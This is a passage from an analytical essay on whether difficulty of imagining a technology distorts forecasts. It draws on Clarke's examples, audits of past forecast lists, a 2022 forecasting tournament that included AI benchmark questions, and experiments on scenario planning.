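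A bank following this advice would trace how a flood would affect its borrowers, the property that secures their loans and its own cash reserves before quantifying the losses. Pendleton and colleagues also propose that people may find a future more plausible when it is easy to construct. They call this ease "simulational fluency", and it is close to ease of imagining. Their "plausibility" covers all four conditions, so it is broader than a future's fit with what someone already knows.

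The paper presents no new data and offers the links between the parts of its framework as proposals for others to test. The evidence it cites concerns the parts separately. In one study, people who imagined climate-related risks as personal experiences saw the risks as greater and behaved in more environmentally friendly ways. That finding is useful for understanding individuals, but a bank's loan policy depends on many people, its regulators and what its competitors do.

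The conditions, as currently stated, are also hard to prove wrong. Whenever an institution ignores a scenario, someone can say afterwards that the scenario was not socially stable or culturally legitimate enough. Inaction may also have a more ordinary cause. A board may clearly picture a flood in 2055 and still do nothing because the costs fall now and the benefits arrive after its members have retired. People also act on futures they consider unlikely, as when they insure a house against fire, so evidence that a scenario changed a decision would not show that it changed anyone's estimate of probability.

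Pendleton and colleagues suggest a way to test part of the framework. Researchers could vary the causal order and the amount of detail in scenario exercises, measure how quickly and easily people construct each future, and see which futures people can still use in later discussions. They hope better exercises would make people less likely to default to familiar, incremental futures. They also warn that a future can be easy to construct but poorly supported, so they want scenarios to show which parts come from evidence and which from imagination.

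### Three meanings of "hard to imagine"

People call a future hard to imagine when nobody has thought of it, when they can't picture it from a description, or when they can picture it but it seems absurd. These are different problems, so the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the others.

A panel in 2026 can't list a way of heating homes that nobody has conceived. The panelists feel no difficulty imagining it because they never try, so experiments on ease of imagining don't apply here. The relevant evidence comes from the experiments with incomplete fault trees and lists of diagnoses, in which people assigned too little probability to the catch-all category. Even these only approximate the panel's situation, because the researchers knew what they had left out. The participants could have thought of a faulty starter, whereas the panel may lack the knowledge to think of the new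 heating system at all.

Direct communication between brains is easy to describe as passing a thought to another person without words, but most people can't picture what it would be like. The closest experimental match is the study of an invented disease, in which students who tried to imagine its obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. However, Anderson found that unfamiliar events were no harder to imagine, so it shouldn't be assumed that every new technology is hard to picture. Fröhling and colleagues describe a proposal to limit simulated-future experiments to technologies at level 4 or above on a nine-level readiness scale, based on the belief that people struggle to picture very early technologies.

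Most of this research, however, asks people to picture an event, while Kahneman and Tversky's theory is about picturing the steps that lead to it. Stoll could presumably picture someone buying a book online, but not how they would pay for it. A person may have a clear image of a city on Mars and no idea how anyone would fund it, or may understand each step towards a brain link without being able to picture the result. The invented-disease study therefore offers little evidence about cases like the city on Mars, where the event is easy to picture but the steps are not.

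Many people can easily picture a machine that grows steaks on the kitchen counter but would find it ridiculous. Experiments on belief help explain this reaction. In *The predictive validity of belief in future occurrence*, D'Argembeau and Garcia Jimenez asked 38 people to each imagine ten events that might happen to them in the coming month and rate how strongly they believed each would happen. Their belief depended largely on how well the event fitted what they knew about their own lives. A month later, 253 of the 380 events had happened. Across this study and a second one covering one week, each extra point of belief on a seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds that an event took place. If an event rated 4 had an even chance, one rated 6 would have odds of four to one, or an 80% chance.

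A feeling that something won't happen can therefore be informative. But these people knew their own schedules and could often make the events happen themselves. When an event didn't happen, they attributed this to internal reasons such as motivation 63% of the time. Someone who laughs at the steak machine is relying on their knowledge of present-day kitchens, which may not apply in 2060.

The feeling can also change for no good reason. Repetition alone made emotional events seem more plausible to Szpunar and Schacter's students, but it had no such effect in Liège on events that clashed with people's plans. Repetition might therefore do little to persuade someone who is sure that nobody will want the machine, but more to persuade someone who hasn't thought much about it.

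## Have forecasters underrated technologies they could not picture?

If people judge futures less likely when they are hard to imagine, history should contain experts who dismissed a technology because they could not see how it would work. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected examples of such experts and divided their mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, a person has all the relevant facts but can't see, or won't accept, what they imply. In a failure of imagination, a person reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

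Clarke's examples of failures of nerve include a paper that the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell published in January 1941. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at very roughly one ton, even with the primitive fuels of the early 1960s. Campbell's several pages of equations were sound, but he had chosen a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel close to the ground. Robert Goddard and other rocket pioneers had published better designs years before. Campbell treated the one bad route he had worked out as the only one, which is the same mistake people make when they judge by the simulation heuristic.

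Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never know anything of the chemistry of the stars. Within half a century of Comte's death, astronomers were routinely using the spectroscope to work it out from starlight. Clarke did not blame Comte, because he thought nobody could have imagined such an instrument. But Comte apparently knew of no way to find out what a star is made of and concluded that there would never be one, which left no room for a catch-all category of unknown methods.

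Clarke also used the term more loosely. In a talk around 1970, he told of a chief engineer of the British Post Office who thought Britain didn't need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer failed to picture what people would do with the telephone, though he could picture the device itself.

### Why famous mistakes prove little

Clarke went looking for embarrassing mistakes, so his collection can't show how often experts make them. Suppose scientists dismiss 1,000 proposed inventions over a century, correctly giving each a 2% chance of working. About 20 will work anyway, and a writer could fill a chapter with those dismissals and make the scientists look foolish. Clarke's best-known law holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. To test it, someone would also have to count the times such scientists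 were right, as they have been about perpetual motion machines, but people rarely collect correct dismissals.

Old quotations also lose their context. Carter and Carter (2010), in *Newcomb Looked to Astronomy's Future*, discuss the American astronomer Simon Newcomb's remark that astronomers seemed to be fast reaching the limits of their knowledge. Hundreds of websites present it as an example of short-sightedness, but few give a proper reference, let alone the context. Clarke mocked Newcomb for a different mistake, an essay arguing that no practical machine could fly people long distances. Newcomb was wrong, but even Clarke conceded that he didn't lack imagination. Newcomb had limited his argument to known materials, machinery and forces, and accepted that a wholly new discovery might make flight practical.

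### Checking whole lists of forecasts

A fairer test is to check every forecast in a list. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45% were. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected about that share to come true, in which case they were far too confident.

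Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test on 435 forecasts from 16 reports about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after its predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

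Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more lenient standard. They gathered 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, a few of them from an adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score those in their own fields from 0 to 1. A prediction counted as entirely true if any country had a fully tested prototype, a product for sale or an experimental system in use.

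| Forecasts | Number checked | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations for 2000 | 100 | Average rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts in Mullins's reports | 128 | Happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | A working system existed somewhere | Average score of 0.76 |

The results differ partly because the studies used different tests. Kott and Perconti mention an earlier study that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to its predicted date. Only 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead passed that test. In their own study, Kott and Perconti removed the forecasts' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available". In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it is difficult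 to learn much from such exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, few come with probabilities, and there is usually no simple method to compare them with.

The bigger problem with using these lists of forecasts as evidence about imagination is that they consist mostly of things someone expected to happen. A wrong entry is therefore usually a technology that someone overrated or mistimed, and a technology that nobody forecast isn't on any list. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this is perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, and consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious as wrongly forecasting one. They also describe a rare study that included negative predictions. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions proved right. That is too small a sample to show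 whether people tend to dismiss too much.

The timing of events gives some evidence of underrating. Mullins found that, across all forecasting methods, events came early about as often as late. But of the 58 forecasts based on expert opinion in the main analysis, almost all from a 1964 study by the American research organisation RAND, 19 had come true, on average about six years sooner than predicted, and 39 had not come true. The experts were apparently too cautious about some technologies and much too hopeful about others. Some of the early arrivals may reflect misread forecasts, though, because several of the RAND forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed. One was for a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins left the largest timing errors out of the analysis, but smaller errors from misreading may remain.

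### Forecasting without a picture

Some kinds of technology were much easier to forecast than others. Albright (2002) found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts in their study scored an average of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

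Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. If so, people don't need a clear picture of a technology to forecast it well. Someone in 1967 could predict "pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated forecasts, without being able to picture a spreadsheet.

### Technologies that people could picture too easily

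The worst-rated forecasts in *The Year 2000* are much easier to picture. Kahn and Wiener expected humans to hibernate for hours or days, and also for months or years. They expected people to use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and to have a cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. A person frozen in a glass case and a harbour blasted out by a bomb are memorable images, but people would still have to keep the sleeper alive for months and deal with radioactive contamination in the harbour.

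Clarke made similar mistakes. In the talk that included the messenger-boy story, he suggested that people could end the servant shortage within a few decades by breeding an intelligent servant, perhaps from chimpanzees. He also thought that big cities were doomed because people would meet by screen. But he correctly predicted that people would read the world's newspapers on a home screen and pay a flat rate for telephone calls at any distance. The good and bad predictions are about equally vivid, so a listener could not have used vividness to tell them apart.

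Clarke's overall record is mixed too. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a research firm to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers: Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* reports that about half of Clarke's and Asimov's predictions were right, compared with about 35% of Heinlein's, many of which were outlandish ideas about space travel. Asimov's successes impressed Karnofsky more than Clarke's did, because Asimov's predictions seemed less obvious when he made them. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, found that those who explained everything with one big idea generally did poorly, even when the idea was correct.

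Military planners can also become attached to a dramatic story. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. The planners may have thought so too, since people also plan for unlikely disasters. Montgomery and Nelson advise scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible and, for instance, not to assume machine-learning methods that don't exist yet. Forecasters who followed that rule would have left out hibernating humans, but in 1835 they would also have left out the spectroscope.

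### The 2022 tournament

AI is the best-documented recent case, because forecasters gave numerical probabilities for events that other people could later check. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier contests, and 89 experts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that helped other participants forecast better. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century.

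The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Did Forecasters Get Right and Wrong in the Largest Existential Risk Forecasting Tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that had them by mid-2025. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

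| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single result like these would mean little. All four together are harder to put down to chance because, by the conjunction rule, they can't be more likely than the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. Still, the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent mistakes, because faster progress in AI would raise every score at once.

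The participants also overrated two climate technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so the AI results alone don't show that experts could better imagine what was coming. The experts may just have been more optimistic about their own fields. Across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

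### AI forecasts since then, and older ones that were too high

The Olympiad result surprised the participants most. By late 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, which are far harder than Olympiad problems. The tournament's scored mathematics questions stop at the contest level, so they can't show how unlikely participants would have considered solving open problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were almost $21 billion in 2025, to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United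 States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected governments to step in, but pictured it happening at another stage, could lose points for a broadly correct idea. This is a drawback of scoring forecasts by their exact wording, but looser scoring would bring back the vagueness that makes older forecasts hard to check.

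Many earlier forecasts overestimated progress in AI. The RAND study of 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, though Muehlhauser points out that nobody can say exactly what would have counted as one. In his talk, Clarke said ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001. He had recently helped create HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so he had a vivid picture of such a machine, but in the talk he didn't describe any steps that would lead to one. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions about the next two decades, which Karnofsky considers too aggressive overall, though with some notable successes.

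AI forecasts have therefore been wrong in both directions, and the overestimates came from people whose job involved imagining thinking machines. This fits the idea that people give higher forecasts for technologies they can easily imagine, but enthusiasts also choose to write about technologies they already believe in.

### Why a low forecast does not reveal its cause

None of these studies reports how easily forecasters could imagine the technologies. A superforecaster may have given AI a 2% chance at the Olympiad because they struggled to picture a machine writing a proof, but there are several other possible reasons for the low forecast.

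Forecasters can also judge a technology unlikely because of a base rate, the share of similar past predictions that came true. Someone who knows that bold claims about technology usually fail to come true on time will start with a low probability, however clearly they can picture the result. This habit is usually sensible and leads to large errors only in exceptional cases.

Another reason is trend-following. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who learns to trust such rules will do well on most questions and badly when progress speeds up. Following a trend can therefore produce both the accurate computer forecasts of 1967 and forecasts about AI that are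 too low, without requiring any imagination.

Forecasters may also know too little about the field. Campbell would have answered differently if he had read Goddard. In *Ezra Karger on What Superforecasters and Experts Think About Existential Risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that superforecasters may give lower estimates of extinction risk because they know too little about it, or experts may give higher ones because they are biased. He adds that researchers don't know how best to ask for very low probabilities. A 2.3% forecast may therefore partly reflect how people answer such questions.

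The scoring can also push forecasts down. Suppose a forecaster privately gives a technology a 20% chance. The organisers count its arrival as 1 and its failure to arrive as 0, and deduct the gap between the forecast and the result. If the forecaster reports 20%, the expected loss is

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If the forecaster reports 0%, they lose a whole point when the technology arrives and nothing when it doesn't, so the expected loss is only 0.20. They therefore score better by calling the technology impossible. If the organisers square each gap before deducting it, the expected loss is 0.16 for reporting 20% and still 0.20 for reporting 0%, so the honest answer scores better. Statisticians call rules that reward honest probabilities "proper", and Muehlhauser notes that some studies of long-range forecasts did not use one. Many used no scoring at all, and there a forecaster's reputation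 may have mattered more. Experts who take every wild idea seriously may lose colleagues' respect long before those who wrongly dismiss an invention might end up in a book like Clarke's.

Forecasters do sometimes mention imagination. In the 2026 survey, those who attributed a larger share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that a catastrophe with no AI involvement is hard to imagine. That looks like the simulation heuristic, but it could also be a sound inference if AI does become part of everything that might go wrong. Their written reasons don't show which it is.

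### A study that could find the cause

To find out whether difficulty of imagining distorts forecasts, researchers would have to measure that difficulty before anyone knows the outcomes. They could start with a random sample of technologies from patent applications and research proposals, so that famous successes and failures would not dominate the list. Participants would first rate how easily they could picture each technology in use and, separately, the steps leading to it. They would then estimate, under a proper scoring rule, the probability that each would reach a defined level of use by a certain date. A second group would give probabilities without rating anything, to check whether the ratings changed the forecasts. Years later, independent judges who had seen neither the ratings nor the forecasts would decide which technologies had reached that level in time.

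Low forecasts for hard-to-imagine technologies would not be enough to show a bias, because those technologies might really be less likely. The test is whether they arrive more often than people predicted. In this invented example, the forecasts are the same in both cases:

| Technologies | Average forecast | Arrivals if ease misleads people | Arrivals if ease is a good guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that are hard to imagine | 10% | 20 | 10 |
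| 100 that are easy to imagine | 40% | 25 | 40 |

If ease of imagining misleads forecasters, they will underrate the hard-to-picture technologies by half and overrate the easy-to-picture ones. If it is a good guide, their forecasts will be well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. The technologies would have to come from many unrelated fields, because otherwise one breakthrough, perhaps in AI, could make 20 of them arrive together and look like proof of a bias.

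The researchers would also have to rule out other explanations. They could record how much each participant knows about the field and calculate what a base rate or simple trend would predict. If hard-to-imagine technologies still arrived more often than expected after allowing for these, difficulty of imagining would be a much more likely explanation. The researchers could test it directly by asking a random subset of participants to imagine some of the technologies several times before forecasting, as Szpunar and Schacter did with everyday events. Higher forecasts from this group would suggest that ease of imagining itself raised them, since the group would have learned nothing new.

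To cover technologies that nobody has thought of yet, the researchers could ask how likely it is that the most common way of heating homes in 2046 will be missing from their list, and ask the same about dozens of other needs. In 2046 they could compare the answers with how often the most common method was missing. For a quicker start, the Institute could add a question about ease of imagining to its regular surveys, many of which already ask about events only a few years away.

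## Does scenario planning widen people's judgements?

Many organisations use scenario planning to stop their managers from dismissing unfamiliar futures. A group writes or reads several different stories about the future and checks its plans against each of them. Government agencies in the United States and France started doing this in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell followed in the late 1960s. Shell's successful response to the 1973 oil crisis drew other companies' attention, and by 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US, said they used scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) recount this history in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They searched for experiments on whether the method changes managers' judgements and found three, all with students.

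### From a question to four stories

The standard version of scenario planning in many fields is Intuitive Logics. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having eight stages. Suppose a rail-freight company uses it to think about driverless trucks.

1. The group agrees on a focal issue: how will driverless trucks affect demand for rail freight by 2045?
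2. Members list the driving forces that could matter, such as sensor prices, crash rates, licensing rules, road tolls and the price of electricity.
3. They link related forces into clusters, which are diagrams of cause and effect that each end in one outcome. Sensor prices, crash rates and licensing rules lead to the share of long truck journeys made without a driver. Tolls and electricity prices lead to the cost of road freight compared with rail. The diagrams don't yet show whether anything will go up or down.
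4. For each cluster, they choose "the two most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes. They might pick 5% and 80% for the share of driverless journeys, and decide that road freight could cost 40% less than rail or 20% more.
5. They rank the clusters by how uncertain the outcomes are and how much they would affect the focal issue, and keep the top two.
6. They cross the two clusters to make a two-by-two matrix.
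7. They note what the world would be like in each quarter of the matrix.
8. They turn each set of notes into a narrative that explains how that world came about.

| | Road costs 40% less than rail | Road costs 20% more than rail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of long truck journeys are driverless | Rail keeps only the heaviest loads | Driverless trucks mostly carry goods to and from rail depots |
| 5% of long truck journeys are driverless | Cheap electric trucks with human drivers undercut rail | Rail runs out of room for new customers |

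The group writes the narratives last, after it has decided which range of outcomes is plausible. If nobody finds it plausible that more than 30% of long journeys could be driverless, none of the four stories will go beyond 30%. A group that judges plausibility by how easily it can imagine an outcome coming about will therefore build its error into the matrix. The list of driving forces also limits the stories. If nobody mentions factories that make goods close to their customers, so that fewer goods travel far, none of the stories will include that possibility.

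### Setting one bias against another

The management scholar Paul Schoemaker gave the best-known psychological argument for scenarios. People tend to be overconfident, so a range they are 90% sure contains the answer does so much less than 90% of the time. People also tend to find detailed stories too believable, as the conjunction fallacy shows. Schoemaker suggested in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that scenario planning works by using the second bias to counteract the first.

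For example, a manager at the rail company might be 90% sure that between 10% and 25% of long truck journeys will be driverless in 2045. She then reads the story in which the share reaches 80%. It persuades her more than it should, and she raises the top of her range to 50%. If her first range was far too narrow, the new one may be about right. But her initial overconfidence and the story's excessive influence won't necessarily cancel out. A dull story might leave her range too narrow, and a gripping one might convince her that the share will reach 80%.

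Scenarios might also work by making people explain more than one outcome. Explaining a single outcome makes it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome undid this effect, even when it was not the opposite of the first, but not when people found it implausible. This approach may therefore fail for the futures that people are most inclined to dismiss.

Schoemaker describes a similar problem in a note to his 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Scenario Planning*. When people had to think of reasons for extreme outcomes, their ranges sometimes became narrower because they did not believe their own reasons. This is a rare hint, outside the invented-disease study, that failing to imagine an outcome convincingly can make it seem less likely, and it suggests that using a weak scenario can be worse than using none.

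The article opens with General Billy Mitchell's proposal that aeroplanes could sink battleships. US Secretary of War Newton Baker thought the idea so nonsensical that he offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while "that nitwit" Mitchell tried to hit it from the air. Baker could easily picture the attack, but he needed a convincing account of how it could succeed, and his reaction suggests he might have laughed at a poor one.

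Some researchers who study long-range energy projections expect scenarios to narrow people's judgements, not widen them as Schoemaker hoped. Past projections of energy use have been systematically overconfident, and these critics argue that detailed storylines will make the problem worse. Each added detail makes a story more convincing, but also makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same outcome. For example, managers who read a vivid story in which a driver shortage leads to driverless trucks might forget that lower insurance costs could also lead to them. If the shortage ended, the managers would then underestimate the chance of driverless trucks. The critics also object that planners usually don't assign probabilities to scenarios, so each reader has to supply their own.

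Some defenders of scenario planning reply that nobody can honestly assign those probabilities. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argue that probabilities are legitimate only when someone can list every possibility, and that the world is too open for such a list. A catch-all category would complete the list on paper, but they object in their 2025 paper that people can still be surprised by possibilities they have acknowledged without naming. Other defenders reply that scenarios are not forecasts. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, describes scenario planning as less about forecasting than about influencing people's perceptions.

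These replies are reasonable, but the rail company still has to decide whether to buy locomotives that will run for thirty years. It can't sensibly do that without some view of how likely the bad outcomes are, even if nobody writes down a number. The replies also don't settle whether scenarios widen or narrow people's views, which researchers can test.

### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Schoemaker ran two such tests with business students. They made forecasts, put ranges around them, worked with scenarios and then gave their ranges again. The questions covered business matters the students had chosen, such as profit margins and market share, and topics like the number of medals at the next Olympics. The ranges became wider. But Schoemaker had no control group that answered twice without scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from answering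 a second time.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none. The participants then forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one, although the conflict should have reminded them that the outcome was uncertain.

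Confidence and uncertainty are different things, so these two results need not conflict, though later researchers often present them as contradictory. A manager might widen her range from 10–25% to 5–80% and feel surer that her forecast is sound, because she has now considered so much. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that any scenario raised people's confidence, while the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty. Scenarios could therefore widen people's ranges, as Schoemaker found, and still make them more confident. The added confidence could be a drawback for a company, since a confident manager may see less need for a backup plan.

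Showing people opposite scenarios may also push their forecasts further apart. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecasting from one scenario gave more extreme answers, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. The four stories in an Intuitive Logics matrix are opposites by design, so a reader may take the 80% story more literally when it appears above the 5% one.

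Derbyshire and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment.

### What happened to transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who make such decisions for a living. They ran three workshops at US transport agencies, where executives, planners and other specialists judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The agencies said they would use the answers in their planning.

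The experts first said in a survey whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four ready-made scenarios, at random but with a similar mix of professions in each group. The experts read a brochure, watched a video and discussed what their scenario would mean for the region. They divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then repeated the survey, and did so again after an afternoon session in which everyone heard about all the scenarios.

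Experts at a state transport department changed 189 of 343 judgements (55%) between the first survey and the last, and experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69%). But the port experts' average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certain and 0.5 means a coin toss. The distribution of confidence at the transport department didn't change significantly either. Some experts became surer and others less sure, in roughly equal measure.

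The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's considered opinion. This makes the 55% and 69% hard to interpret. Any shift in a recommendation or in confidence counted as a change, and people who answer the same survey twice in a week often move by a step for no reason. The port's survey had seven levels of confidence and the transport department's had four, so the port experts had more chances to register a small shift, which alone might explain why their figure was higher.

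The direction of the changes is more informative, because it usually matched the group's verdict on the investment. After working with a single scenario, the port experts changed 62 judgements about investments their group had found useful in that scenario, and 63% of those changes favoured the investment. They also changed 70 judgements about investments the group had found wasteful, and 69% of those changes went against the investment. Random variation would not produce this pattern. However, the same experts had voted on the group's verdict, so an expert who had come to favour a railway line for any reason could both vote for it and rate it more highly in the survey.

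If the scenarios did cause these shifts, they may not have improved the experts' judgements. Each expert was assigned a scenario by chance, and spending the morning on it gave them no evidence that this future was more likely than the others. Yet when asked what the agency should do in the real world, they leaned towards what would suit their scenario. Critics of detailed storylines worry about this effect. Experts who had been highly certain of a judgement beforehand were less swayed. At the transport department, they changed 36% of such judgements after one scenario, compared with 56% of judgements overall.

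The third workshop, at a federal agency, provides the best evidence that scenarios can lead to more cautious plans. Its 27 experts considered four ways to invest, ranging from committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, to setting money aside for a type of infrastructure and choosing projects later. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. People who expect a wider range of futures should want more flexibility, so this shift is indirect evidence that the experts' views widened. But the experts could see from the survey which options were flexible, and after a day of talking about uncertainty they may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for.

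### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

In a 2025 experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues examined the step where a group chooses its extreme outcomes. Users of Intuitive Logics ask for "plausible" extremes because they think the word "probable" would limit people to past experience. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that "plausible" is just as limiting, since people also judge plausibility by what they already know. They thought that asking for a "surprising" value might work better, because a surprise conflicts with that knowledge.

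The participants were 264 British and other native English speakers with university degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a short training exercise, each participant studied diagrams of the forces behind two outcomes, deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the UK. They saw the August 2021 figures (2,989 deaths in the month and a typical house price of £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. Depending on their group, they were asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

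| Word in the question | House price, low to high | Width | Monthly deaths, low to high | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £191,000 to £385,000 | £193,000 | 1,800 to 26,900 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £222,000 to £313,000 | £91,000 | 1,500 to 8,900 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £232,000 to £307,000 | £76,000 | 1,500 to 6,600 | 5,100 |

(Half the diagrams were simple and half complex. These figures are the midpoints between the averages for the two kinds, rounded.)

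For house prices, the "surprising" ranges were wider than the "plausible" ones by 0.66 standard deviations and wider than the "probable" ones by 0.85, which are fairly large effects. For deaths, the differences were only 0.29 and 0.33, even though the averages look further apart. A few very large answers seem to have raised the average. Among people who saw the simple diagram and the word "surprising", the average high estimate was 41,095, with a standard deviation three times that size.

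The result for deaths also depends on the choice of statistical test. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. That is defensible, because Derbyshire and colleagues had predicted the direction. But on a two-sided test, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would have a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for house prices would be well below the threshold on either test.

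"Plausible" did slightly better than "probable" for house prices, by 0.27 standard deviations. The difference for deaths was 0.19 and could have been chance. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat the two words as much the same. They may be right, but they chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could easily have missed a small one. When people in the "plausible" group rated what the word meant, their answers about whether an event was likely formed one cluster and their answers about whether it followed from a compelling story formed another. They apparently distinguished a good story from a likely one, though this hardly affected the numbers they gave.

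The complexity of the diagrams made no clear difference to the ranges. This casts some doubt on the value of the third stage of Intuitive Logics, in which groups spend time linking forces together. Derbyshire and colleagues suggest that complexity may have had two effects that cancelled out, because extra causes leave more room for extreme outcomes but also make a diagram harder to follow.

A more basic difficulty is that people asked for a surprising number will naturally give one outside the range they expect. A participant could write £385,000 and still be sure that house prices would hardly move. The experiment shows that the word changes the numbers people give. Participants were not asked how likely they thought their extreme values were, so it is unknown whether the word also changed their beliefs.

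Asking for a surprising extreme rather than a plausible one may still be useful. If the rail company's managers would then go to 80% driverless journeys instead of stopping at 30%, changing that one word would at least make them write a story about 80%. But they would find that future hard to believe, and Hirt and Markman's results suggest that explaining an implausible outcome does little to loosen people's attachment to a favourite one. Widening the matrix could therefore make the stories at its edges less persuasive.

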